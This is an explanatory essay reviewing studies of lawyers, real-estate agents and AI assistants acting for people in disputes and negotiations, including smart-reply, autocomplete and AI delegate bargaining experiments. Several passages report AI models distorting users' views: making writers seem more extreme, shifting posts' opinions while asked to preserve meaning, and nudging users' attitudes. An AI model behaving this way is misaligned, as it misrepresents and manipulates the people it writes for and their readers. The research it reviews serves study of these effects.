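Most litigators claim to follow a strategy known as tit-for-tat, cooperating until the other side stops and only then retaliating. If they all did, nobody would start a fight. Gilson and Mnookin argue that fights start when one lawyer misreads the other. A reasonable objection to a request for documents can look like obstruction, so the other lawyer retaliates, the first responds in kind, and the retaliation continues. In a computer tournament that included such errors, tit-for-tat came eighth out of 13, and a more forgiving strategy won. Assistants that read mild positions as extreme ones, as the models tested by Liu and colleagues did, would introduce the same kind of error.

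### Cooperative agents in the laboratory

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the argument on 86 Harvard law students, who played for money. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against another student's agent. Agent A always cooperated, agent B always defected, and agent C followed a mixture that the student set in advance. Students earned $5 each if both chose A and $3 each if both chose B. If one chose A and the other chose B, the student with A earned $1 and the student with B earned $7.

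For 40 of the students, the first choice was final, and 17.5 percent of them chose A. The other 46 knew they could switch if they chose A and met a different agent, and 76.1 percent of them chose A. Nine of those who chose A met a B or a C, and all nine switched. Croson and Mnookin reported that cooperative moves rose from 39 to 80.4 percent, but the second figure matches the students' choices before any switching. After the nine switched, about 64 percent of the moves were cooperative, still a large increase.

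Both groups had agents on both sides, so the experiment shows the value of seeing the other side's choice and being able to respond, not the effect of having an agent. The agents also could not misread a move or give in to a client, so they are poor models of lawyers but fairly good models of an AI delegate with fixed, visible instructions.

### When unions and employers hired lawyers

Field data are less encouraging. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) examines 814 wage disputes between New Jersey towns and their public safety workers, mainly police officers, from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals. The table shows the paper's results alongside figures it took from three older studies.

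| Dispute and result | Neither side has a lawyer | Only the side named in the first column | Only the other side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey wages: employer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Dismissal grievances: union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Pittsburgh civil claims: share of the claim that the plaintiff gets | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| California divorces: mother gets physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

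In New Jersey, a lawyer helped a great deal if the other side had none. When both sides had one, employers won about as often as when neither did, and the two rates, 41 and 45 percent, were not significantly different statistically. Although neither side gained an advantage when both hired lawyers, each still had reason to hire one. A lawyer cost a union about $5,000 and an employer up to $15,000, while a permanent 1 percent pay rise was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, so a unit of five to ten officers was enough to justify the expense. Both sides had lawyers in 30 percent of cases in 1978. By the end of the period, each side hired one in about 90 percent of cases.

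The Pittsburgh figures don't fit the dilemma as neatly. Against a defendant without a lawyer, a plaintiff whose lawyer takes a third of the award keeps about 55 percent of the claim, slightly less than the 60 percent the plaintiff would get alone. Hiring a lawyer is worthwhile only if the defendant has one, because the plaintiff then keeps 43 percent instead of 24. Help that cost almost nothing, such as a chat assistant, would be worth using whether or not the defendant had a lawyer. More people would then use it, but when both sides did, they would waste less money than if both hired lawyers.

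Selection could explain part of these gaps, since lawyers may refuse weak cases and the fathers who hire one may be those who want custody. For the 620 New Jersey cases with known proposals, Ashenfelter and colleagues adjusted for the average of the two sides' proposals. They still estimated that a union's lawyer raised the award an arbitrator would favour by 2.12 percentage points and that an employer's lawyer lowered it by 2.48. The adjustment can't rule out hidden differences, such as a better-organised union. Ashenfelter and colleagues also cited trials that randomly offered people lawyers and tended to find a benefit, but these trials varied the help on only one side.

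A bigger limitation in applying the data to AI assistants is that every New Jersey case had already failed to settle, so the table can't show whether lawyers make settlement more or less likely. The arbitrator also had to choose between two figures, which left no room for the kind of trade that a landlord and tenant might find in a longer lease. The data are good evidence that two representatives can cancel each other out, but they provide little evidence about joint gain beyond the fees.

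In one respect, lawyers seem to have done more than cancel out each other's influence. From 1978 to 1983, the two proposals were about 0.6 percentage points closer together when the employer had a lawyer, which suggests that lawyers talked some employers out of unrealistic offers. The effect disappeared after 1983, and union lawyers never had a measurable one.

Gilson and Mnookin had objected to an earlier version of this study. They argued that if a union can see that the employer has hired a lawyer and then hire its own, neither side risks much by starting without one. Ashenfelter and colleagues pointed out that these cases usually lasted several months and sometimes more than a year, so the first side to hire gained time. They also noted that some unions and employers have agreed in their contracts to send certain grievances to an "expedited arbitration" that usually bars lawyers.

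### One agent or one firm on both sides

In American real estate, one agent sometimes represents both the buyer and the seller, which is called dual agency. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) notes that some scholars and state laws also use the term when the buyer and seller have different agents from the same firm. This second arrangement is closer to a landlord and tenant who each have an AI assistant from the same company.

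A dual agent, who represents both the buyer and the seller, can earn more from a sale at a lower price. Suppose a $400,000 house carries a 5 percent commission, which two agents would normally split. A listing agent who also finds the buyer keeps the full $20,000. If the listing agent instead waited for another agent's buyer who would pay $10,000 more, their half would be only $10,250. *Determinants of dual agency transactions* (Waller and Li, 2026) identifies the commission split as one influence on whether brokers promote matches within the firm, along with pricing, the length of the contract and the cost of searching.

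The evidence on price is mixed. Zillow's *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (2026) reports that sellers who shared an agent with the buyer lost about $2,165 each between 2023 and 2025. Zillow compared sale prices with its own estimates from three months earlier, adjusted for local price changes. This comparison can't show that sharing an agent caused the loss, and Zillow, which runs a public listings site, has a commercial interest in the subject. A Chicago broker and an economist who reviewed the findings for the trade outlet RISMedia (2026) both accepted that these sellers got less, but were less sure how much less. Zillow's press release also quotes the broker.

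Kadiyali, Prince and Simon (2012), in *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate a Cause for Concern?*, found that dual agency, where the buyer and seller share an agent, had no overall effect on price in 10,888 sales on Long Island. But this average combined two opposing effects, one that could harm sellers and one that could harm buyers, so it is weak evidence that a shared agent serves both clients well. The researchers also found little evidence that banning dual agency would help.

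Kadiyali and colleagues found no clear link between dual agency and time to sale, while Brastow and Waller found in *Dual Agency Representation* (2013) that dual-agency homes sold faster. These sales were more likely near the beginning or end of the seller's contract with the agent. An early sale may mean that the agent already knew a suitable buyer, which saves everyone time, or that the agent closed the deal before other buyers could compete. A late sale may happen because the agent is about to lose the listing.

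States deal with the conflict mainly by requiring consent. Eight states effectively ban dual agency, according to the Consumer Federation of America, but elsewhere an agent generally has to tell both clients about it and get their agreement. In California, a dual agent may know both clients' price limits, but the Civil Code also forbids the agent to reveal, without permission, that the seller would accept less or the buyer would pay more.

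Disclosure may reduce the harm. *The Impact of Dual Agency* (Gardiner, Heisler and colleagues, 2007) studied Hawaii, which began to require full disclosure in 1984. Having one firm handle both sides of a sale lowered prices by 8 percent before the law and by 1.4 percent afterwards, though these sales remained about 8 percent quicker than others. Other changes in the market could have contributed to the smaller effect on prices.

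An AI company that charges a flat subscription doesn't earn a second commission by serving both sides, so it lacks a real estate agent's main motive for doing so. But it can still hold confidential information from both. Agents told Kadiyali and colleagues that firms often hold meetings to match their listings with their own buyers. The equivalent would be an AI company using a tenant's chats to advise the landlord.

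### How assistants differ from lawyers

An assistant can't easily acquire the reputation that Gilson and Mnookin's argument requires, because the other party may not see the assistant or its instructions. A company could promise that its assistants will never bluff, whatever the user asks. Like a large law firm, it would have a lot to lose by breaking that promise, and no single client would be important enough to force it to do so. But its users could leave at any point. A tenant can paste the whole conversation into a rival assistant in seconds, whereas a client who dismisses a lawyer halfway through a case must pay a new one to learn the case.

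A lawyer paid by the hour earns more when a dispute lasts longer. A flat fee for an AI assistant removes that incentive, but it also removes the client's financial reason to drop the dispute. Few tenants would pay a lawyer to dispute a $60 cleaning charge, but a fifth AI-drafted letter about it costs nothing extra.

Lawyers who lie to a court risk losing their licence. AI assistants face no such discipline, although some people have proposed legal duties for them. However, an AI company can decide in advance that its assistant won't draft a false threat, whereas a lawyer's duty to the client can require a fight that the lawyer would rather avoid.

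Lawyers who specialize in divorce in the same city also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a reason to show restraint. AI assistants usually keep no record of how each other behaved in earlier disputes, so when a landlord and tenant each use one, any restraint based on future dealings has to come from the parties themselves.

Because people can get an AI assistant quickly, they may feel less pressure to adopt one first. A New Jersey union that hired a lawyer first might gain an advantage for months, but a tenant who learns that the landlord has an assistant can get one within minutes. If each party could see whether the other had an assistant, neither would risk much by starting without one. But speed also makes misreadings more dangerous. A lawyer's angry letter may wait overnight for the client's approval, while two assistants with permission to send messages could exchange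 a dozen angry replies before either party looks at their phone.

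## Experiments on suggested messages between two people

In the New Jersey data, the unions with lawyers may also have had better cases. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning help at random. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues did this with 219 pairs in the smart-reply experiment that Naaman describes, reported in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023). The smart replies offered much weaker help than a current assistant does.

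### What a partner's smart replies do

The participants were crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where clients sometimes reject finished work unfairly. Each pair of strangers had to agree in a text chat on the three best changes the site could make to deal with this. The researchers randomly decided, separately for each person, whether to show Google's suggested replies. Nobody knew whether their partner had the suggestions or which of their partner's messages came from them. The average chat lasted about seven minutes and contained 21 messages, and suggested replies made up 14.3 percent of messages. People with access sent 10.2 percent more messages per minute, but their partners didn't speed up significantly.

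Afterwards, each person rated how cooperative, warm and dominant the partner had been. They also guessed how often the partner had used smart replies.

Hohenstein and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of using smart replies, not just of having access to them. Comparing heavy users with light users would be misleading, since friendly people might tap more suggestions. So the researchers used access, which was assigned at random and increased use, as an instrument. Suppose access raises a person's share of smart replies from 0 to 20 percent, and partners rate people with access 3 points higher. If access affects the ratings only through the smart replies people send, each 10-percentage-point increase in use raises ratings by 1.5 points.

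By this method, a partner whose use of smart replies was 10 percentage points higher scored about 1.6 points higher on cooperation, a measure that combines seven ratings from 1 to 7. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.3 to 2.9 points. Warmth ratings also rose, but dominance ratings didn't change.

The calculation assumes that suggestions don't affect the messages people type themselves. Wenker (2023), in *Who Wrote this?*, argues that they do, because a suggestion primes people to answer differently even if they don't tap it. Hohenstein and colleagues found that just having access to suggestions didn't significantly change the tone of what people typed, but it could have changed the content.

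When one person used more smart replies, the other person's messages became more positive, including the ones they typed themselves. The effect was small. A 10-percentage-point increase in one person's use raised the tone of the other's typed messages by about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The published analysis adjusts for whether the rater had access to smart replies, but it assumes that a partner's use of them has the same effect either way, so it doesn't test whether the effect changes when both people have them. Suppose a partner's use adds 2 points to the rating given by someone without smart replies. If the rater has them too, it might add 5 points, because two cheerful people encourage each other, or subtract 1, because the exchange starts to sound hollow. The analysis would produce a single average in both cases. A sample of 219 pairs is also small for this question, since detecting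 a difference between two effects takes roughly four times as many people as detecting an ordinary effect of the same size.

The setting also limits the results. In an earlier version of the paper, Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues (2021) point out that the participants were anonymous, met once and used desktop computers. Friends or co-workers might react differently to a partner's cheerful suggested replies, because they know how that person usually writes.

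### Whoever writes the suggestions influences the tone

In a further experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues assigned both people in each of 291 pairs to the same condition. They saw Google's suggested replies, only positive suggestions such as "I can't agree more", only negative ones such as "No you are not", or no suggestions. Conversations with negative suggestions were about a third of a standard deviation more negative than those with positive or Google suggestions. Google's replies had much the same effect as the positive set, but they didn't make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions. The 2021 version had reported a significant increase.

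When the researchers removed the smart replies from the transcripts, the differences in tone almost disappeared. The suggestions had changed the conversations because people sent them, and had little effect on what people typed. This weakens the case for a spillover onto typed messages, which rests on one modest result from the other experiment. Both results can still be true, since comparing whole groups could miss a small effect that depends on how much a partner uses the suggestions.

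Naaman describes a smaller laboratory study by Mieczkowski and colleagues (2021), in which 35 pairs worked on a referential task, where one person typically describes something so that the other can identify it. Only some participants had Google's smart replies, and the suggestions again made messages more positive. Notes on the paper by the blogger blu3mo say that the language senders typed themselves didn't change and that accuracy didn't fall. However, the positive tone may have made partners seem less socially attractive, which is the opposite of what Hohenstein and colleagues found. The tasks may explain the difference, since enthusiasm could help two people agree on a list but annoy someone who just needs to know which object the other means.

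Companies that suggest messages have to make choices about tone. Early versions of Google's system suggested "I love you" more often than anything else, according to Wenker, so the developers added filters for emotional statements. Another rule made the system offer a negative reply when its top three suggestions included a positive one but no negative one. If both people use the same product, such rules affect both sides of the conversation.

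A company can influence how people read messages too. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examined a feature on X that asks the AI model Grok to explain a post. They used X's published instructions to have Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Of Grok's statements about the pro-choice posts, 35 percent supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. Of its statements about the pro-life posts, most supported the post and 4 percent opposed it. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed a line telling Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives".

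### Blaming the AI when a conversation fails

In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) studied what people think of each other after a conversation fails. They asked 113 students to agree with a partner on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner worked for the researchers and followed a script that either allowed or prevented agreement. Half the students used WhatsApp and half used Google Allo, which offered smart replies. The partner never sent any of Allo's suggestions, so the assistance was one-sided.

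When the talks failed, students on WhatsApp assigned 83.5 percent of the responsibility to their partner. Students on Allo assigned 64 percent to their partner and 20 percent to themselves, which left about 16 percent for the AI. When the talks succeeded, students on Allo gave the AI almost none of the credit. Hohenstein and Jung had predicted that the partner would get more of the blame for failed talks when AI was present.

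Part of the shift could come from the questionnaire. Students on WhatsApp could divide responsibility only between themselves and their partner, while students on Allo had a third option. Some people will assign a little blame to any option listed. But this doesn't explain why students also trusted their partner more on Allo, whether the talks succeeded or failed. The two apps differed in other ways, so the smart replies may not be the only reason for these results.

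If both people have an assistant, each person can blame a bad exchange on either assistant. A tenant who thinks the landlord's assistant wrote a rude message may be more willing to try again. But the landlord can also use her assistant as an excuse for a rude message she meant.

### Actual use and suspected use

In Hohenstein and colleagues' experiment, a partner's actual use of smart replies improved ratings of that partner. But the more people thought their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative and warm, and the more dominant, they rated that partner, even after the researchers adjusted for actual use. People were also poor at guessing how much their partner had used them. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so actual use explained about 5 percent of the variation in the guesses.

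The researchers randomly assigned access to suggested messages, but they did not randomly assign suspicion. Some people may therefore have suspected that the messages were canned because their partner seemed cold, rather than finding their partner cold because they were suspicious. Testing whether suspicion itself does harm requires an experiment that varies what people believe about the same text.

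Diamond (2024), in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, tested whether people rate a text message differently when told that AI helped write it. Twenty-six volunteers, mostly university students in science and technology, each rated 18 short messages for tone, clarity and how well they conveyed the writer's intent. Diamond randomly labeled a third of the messages as written with AI help and a third as written without it, and left the rest unlabeled. Ratings did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

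The title is stronger than the data can support. Messages with the AI label scored 0.33 points lower on clarity, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those labelled as written without AI. Given the margin of error, the label could lower scores by up to 0.84 points or raise them slightly. Diamond acknowledges that a larger sample might reveal an effect. The volunteers also rated isolated messages, not the people who sent them. A landlord who thinks a machine wrote a tenant's message can find it clear and still consider the tenant less sincere.

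Better evidence for a penalty comes from an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2019), which Naaman describes. They showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and told some readers that AI had written a number of them. Those readers trusted a profile less if it sounded more like AI, even when it wasn't labeled. Diamond, reviewing the same research, adds that readers who believed AI had written every profile trusted the hosts about as much as readers who believed humans had written them all. If that also holds for conversations, the penalty might fade once people assume that everyone has an assistant. But profiles are one-way communication, and the readers didn't have to bargain or reconcile with the hosts.

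These results suggest that suspicion does some harm, though probably less than the correlation in the smart-reply experiment implies. The harm also often falls on the wrong person. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into three-person text chats, some of which secretly included AI agents as teammates. Participants identified 32 percent of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28 percent of the humans, which was not measurably better than guessing. Quick replies raised suspicion. These agents took part on their own rather than assisting a person, but the same suspicion of quick replies could hurt someone who simply types fast. It could also partly offset the benefit of smart replies, which make their users answer faster.

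### When AI writes the whole message

A smart reply is usually a few words long, so the sender can easily check it. Current assistants write whole paragraphs, which people rarely correct. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured how such paragraphs change a reader's impression of the writer. In the main study, 1,501 adults in the UK rated their agreement with three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their view. They changed only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI paragraphs to their own 63 percent of the time.

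About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On scales from 0 to 100, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry with AI help. The distortion was largest when the model had only the writer's rating or list of reasons to work from, and about half as large when it had the writer's own paragraph.

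A quarrel may be less likely to escalate when both sides seem less angry, but harder to settle when both seem more extreme and more certain. This study can't show which effect is stronger, because the readers never replied. It does suggest that tone is a poor guide to whether two people using assistants are nearing agreement. The landlord and tenant could exchange increasingly pleasant messages while each concludes that the other won't compromise.

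Writers disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme, but they approved text that did so, probably in part because it was also clearer and more informative. Readers trusted assisted writers more, and found their arguments more persuasive, when the AI distorted the writers' views more. A writer who wants to win the argument therefore has some reason to accept the distortion.

### Assistants that change their users' minds

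AI can also change what its user believes. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) that Naaman describes, 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an autocomplete tool that favoured one side, and both their writing and their opinions shifted toward that side.

Two later experiments, with 2,582 people in total, extended this to other issues. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found that people's views moved towards the AI's position both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. Most didn't notice the bias. The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and occurred even among people who didn't accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed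 Study Finds*. Biased suggestions also changed opinions more than reading prepared arguments did, as reported in Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

One explanation is that writers partly persuade themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how suggestions draw a writer's attention to an idea, which the writer then develops using their own experiences and tone until the argument feels like their own. That study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, but its account fits the experiments, in which people's opinions shifted more after writing with an opinionated tool than after reading its arguments.

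The researchers built the bias into these tools on purpose, and the participants wrote alone. An ordinary assistant may have a weaker effect, but ordinary assistants also have leanings. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. On at least some topics, all nine shifted the opinions expressed in the posts in a consistent direction, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. A model's stated opinion only moderately predicted the direction of the shift. For example, the models expressed favourable views of atheism when asked directly, but tended to make other people's posts less favourable to it.

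### When both people use the same model

If two people use assistants with the same leaning, each receives messages that the other's assistant has pushed in that direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this for social networks, and the same equations apply to two people. At each step, a person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinion in the message they have just read. The assistant moves every outgoing message part of the way towards its position.

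Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, are discussing school uniforms. On a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour), both start at 40. The assistant moves each message a fifth of the way towards 80, so an opinion of *a* comes out as 0.8*a* + 16. If the friends are open-minded and give their starting opinions a weight of only 20 percent, two assisted friends settle where

*a* = 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × (0.8*a* + 16).

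This gives *a* ≈ 58. The table also shows what happens if only Ana has an assistant, and if the friends are more stubborn and give their starting opinions a weight of 50 percent.

| Who has an assistant | Open-minded friends end at | Stubborn friends end at |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Ana 40, Ben 40 | Ana 40, Ben 40 |
| Ana only | Ana 50, Ben 53 | Ana 43, Ben 45 |
| Both | Ana 58, Ben 58 | Ana 47, Ben 47 |

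The assistant's first edit moves a message by only 8 points, from 40 to 48. Repeated edits shift the opinions of open-minded friends by 18 points, so two people who were mildly against uniforms end up mildly in favour. Stubborn friends shift by less than 8 points. With an assistant of this strength, the final shift exceeds the first edit only if people give their starting opinions a weight below about 44 percent.

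When only Ana has an assistant, Ben's opinion shifts more than hers because he reads her edited messages while she reads his unedited ones. Adding a second assistant increases the shift, but by less than the first did. The model leaves out Williams-Ceci and colleagues' finding that writing with a biased assistant changes the writer's opinion. If the model included this effect, Ana's opinion would also shift more.

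The researchers ran simulations on part of Twitter's network, with about 80,000 users, 60 percent of whom let AI edit their posts. The average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the AI's initial bias. Both the simulations and the example assume that readers take edited messages at face value, but a close friend might notice that Ana has never cared about uniforms and ask her what she really thinks.

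Agreement between the friends would also be misleading. Ana might take Ben's growing support for uniforms as independent evidence that she should change her mind, even though the same model had nudged them both. Using assistants from different companies may not help much. Tsirtsis and colleagues found broadly similar biases across five families of models. Röttger and colleagues tested three models and found that no two significantly distorted a reader's impression in opposite directions.

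### How people start to sound alike

AI help also makes different people sound more alike. Röttger and colleagues found that readers' impressions of assisted writers varied less on 22 of the 29 qualities they measured. Assistance changed the weakest impressions most. For example, writers who seemed unconfident without help gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. A landlord reading an assisted message would find it harder to tell whether the tenant was sure about leaving or only thinking about it.

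Similarly, people often rate AI replies to someone in distress as more empathic than human ones, but *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) finds that these replies follow templates. One such reply can be comforting, but someone who gets much the same reply from three friends may wonder whether any of them wrote it.

Models also adapt their grammar to their conversation partner's without being told to, according to *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025). If each person's assistant reads the whole thread before drafting a reply, the two people's sentences could grow more alike even though neither person adjusted to the other.

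## Experiments on bargaining between people who have AI help

Bargaining experiments can show whether AI help left anyone better off, because the researchers decide what each item is worth to each participant and can add up the gains afterwards. Ratings of how warm a partner seemed can't show this. An early example, *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* (2019), collected 300 online sales negotiations and gave tips or live coaching only to sellers. Later experiments have given AI help to everyone, or varied who gets it and how good it is.

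### Trading chips with an advisor, a coach or a delegate

The chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues involved 243 people in groups of three. Each player had private values for the chip colours. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer chose one of them at random to make the trade. After nine turns, players kept whatever value they had gained.

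Suppose a red chip is worth 20 cents to Mia and 50 cents to Leo, while a green chip is worth 60 cents to her and 40 cents to him. If she swaps five reds for five of his greens, she gains $2 and he gains 50 cents. If she gives seven reds for the five greens, she gains $1.60 and he gains $1.50. The second trade creates more value ($3.10 instead of $2.50) and divides it more evenly, even though it looks less fair. Players can easily miss trades like this when they can't see each other's values.

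*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment without AI, in which groups achieved an average of 53.7 percent of the maximum possible gain, partly because people favoured small trades and one-for-one swaps. In the new experiment, each group played three games in random order, with access to an advisor in one, a coach in another and a delegate in the third. All three assistants ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 59.5 percent when it played as every participant in a simulation.

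Access to the delegate raised the group score by 8.4 percentage points, to about 62 percent. The advisor added 0.6 points and the coach 2.6, and neither result was distinguishable from zero. The delegate's result is only suggestive, because it was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for comparing three arrangements with the groups that had no AI (the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10).

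Another weakness of the comparison with the 216 people in the earlier experiment is that the two papers disagree about what those people were paid. Zhu and colleagues say both experiments paid $10 plus a bonus, but Qian and colleagues report a base payment of $4 and an average total of $12.24 for the earlier one. That implies an average bonus of about $8, compared with $4.50 in the new experiment. The 7.8-point difference between the delegate and the advisor doesn't depend on the older groups, so it is better evidence that the form of help matters.

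Participants' preferences didn't match these results. When asked which form of help they would choose for another game, 44 percent picked the advisor, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted none. One person who liked the advisor wrote, "I still have full control."

### How people weakened the AI's offers

Zhu and colleagues attribute the weak results for the advisor and the coach to what they call a human filter. The AI tended to propose trades of 12 or 13 chips, while people acting alone proposed about 10. In the advisor games, people asked for a suggestion on 55 percent of their offers and sent 71 percent of those suggestions unchanged. When they edited one, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5 percent of its users changed an offer after its comments, and people kept 96 percent of their decisions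 to accept or decline, even when it recommended the opposite.

Filtering does occur, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. By these figures, the advisor's unedited suggestions made up about 39 percent of all offers in its games, not far below the delegate's 48.5 percent. Accepted offers made with the advisor's help, including edited ones, created an average joint gain of 3.20 on the game's payoff scale, compared with 3.29 for the delegate's accepted offers. The difference was bigger for offers people made without help, which created an average joint gain of 2.68 in the advisor games and 3.11 in the delegate games.

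Zhu and colleagues found that players who never used the delegate for an offer gained 21.6 percent more than players in the older groups without AI, and did slightly better than the delegate's users in the same games. They suggest that the delegate acted as a "market maker", improving other people's trades by putting good offers in front of everyone. If the result is real, it is a positive spillover and evidence against the fear that a delegate enriches its user by exploiting people without one.

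However, the 21.6 percent figure is not quite statistically significant before correction (p = 0.054), and the p-value rises to 0.16 afterwards. Players also chose whether to delegate, so skilled bargainers, who would have done well anyway, may have played by hand when the only alternative was to give up control. Zhu and colleagues accept that this probably explains part of the gain, because the advisor games had just as many good AI-assisted trades, yet people who didn't use the advisor gained nothing from them.

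Time pressure may also have favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds for a proposal, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. Someone using the advisor or the coach then had to read the reply and decide what to do, while the delegate acted without that step. The advisor might do better in an unhurried email exchange.

People's caution may also serve a purpose. A one-for-one swap is easy to recognise as fair, which helps when two people will deal with each other again. The chip traders were anonymous and the game was short, so they had little to gain from goodwill. A landlord who overrules her assistant and offers the tenant a simple, even split may lose some money this month but keep a reliable tenant for another year.

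### Access for everyone is not use by everyone

In the delegate games, all three players had an AI delegate but often bargained without it. About 65 percent of players used the delegate for at least one offer. If they decided independently, all three players did so in only about 27 percent of groups. Delegates handled 48.5 percent of offers but only 26 percent of responses, so they handled both the offer and the response perhaps one time in eight.

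Access to the delegate raised the average player's score by 0.028, measured as a share of the group's maximum gain. Because only 65 percent of players used the delegate, Zhu and colleagues divide this by 0.65 and get 0.043. That would be the effect of using the delegate if people who didn't use it were unaffected. But those people scored 0.039 above the older groups, while the users scored only 0.022 above them. Much of the 0.043 therefore reflects gains that went to other players, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

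The experiment is best read as a test of a policy, such as a rental website offering every landlord and tenant the same optional assistant. It can't show what would happen if everyone relied on the assistant throughout the negotiation.

### When people can see that they face an AI

Zhu and colleagues hid AI use from the other players. They warn that the benefits to those players might disappear if the players knew about it, because they could become suspicious or defensive. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested the effect of labelling players as AI. All 2,234 participants were human and received no AI help, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Players didn't know which label the others saw for them.

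Groups of three had to divide 12 points. Any two players could close a deal and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.73 a round, about 18 percent less than the £0.88 earned by those labelled as human. Players labelled as AI were left out of deals slightly more often, but about 71 percent of the gap came from getting less when they were included. The bias already appeared in the opening offers, where players labelled as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the one labelled as human and 2.4 to the one labelled as AI.

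The label mostly shifted money between players. In groups where everyone appeared as AI, players averaged £0.77 a round, compared with £0.81 where everyone appeared as human. If that pattern carries over to real assistants, a visible assistant costs its user most when other people don't have one. That could leave nobody wanting to adopt an assistant first, even if everyone would gain from adopting them together.

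People also have a financial reason to hide their assistants. Players earned more when they were labeled human, whatever labels their two opponents had. The difference was about £0.15 a round against two opponents labeled human and £0.10 against two labeled AI.

To test whether people are kinder to an AI when they know it represents a person, Godazgar and colleagues described the AI players as delegates for humans in half of the experiment and as independent agents in the other half. The gap was £0.148 a round for delegates and £0.160 for independent agents. The researchers found little sign that describing the AI players as delegates helped, but they can't rule out a modest benefit.

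*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment at the University of Osaka in which 78 people bargained over how to divide 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. The two sides took turns making offers, and delay reduced what both could earn. First offers averaged 41.7 points to a human opponent and 38.2 to the AI. In a third version, a participant had a 50 percent chance of being paid from the earnings of an AI that had bargained with somebody else, so the AI's points could become a person's money. The average first offer to the AI was almost the same, at 38.3.

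Responses to the AI's offers changed much more. People accepted 86.0 percent of its offers of less than half the points when its earnings counted for nobody, and 97.6 percent when they might count for someone. The AI offered 40 points almost every time, so people in both versions were judging nearly identical offers. A responder who turned down 40 points couldn't end up with more, because the delay reduced even a full 100 points to 40. Refusing was therefore a way to punish the AI without gaining anything, and people did it less often when a person might lose earnings as a result.

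That is Fu and colleagues' interpretation, but participants may have had a more selfish motive. To avoid steering behaviour, the researchers told them only that their own pay might depend on the AI's earnings, without explicitly mentioning a benefit to someone else. Some may have accepted a poor offer because they thought the AI's share might come back to them. The sample was also small, with 26 people in each version of the experiment making repeated decisions.

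Both experiments suggest that people offer an AI little more when they know a person benefits. In Osaka, knowing this may have made them less willing to reject a deal. If a tenant lets an AI negotiate for him, the landlord might therefore open with a worse offer than she would make to him in person, but be no more likely to walk away.

### When one side has the better model

Two people can both have assistants and still get very unequal help. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested this with 69 of its employees. In *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then acted as delegates throughout, trading real possessions on a workplace chat platform.

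The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants didn't know about this difference until the end. Only the deals in one of the all-Opus markets were carried out.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

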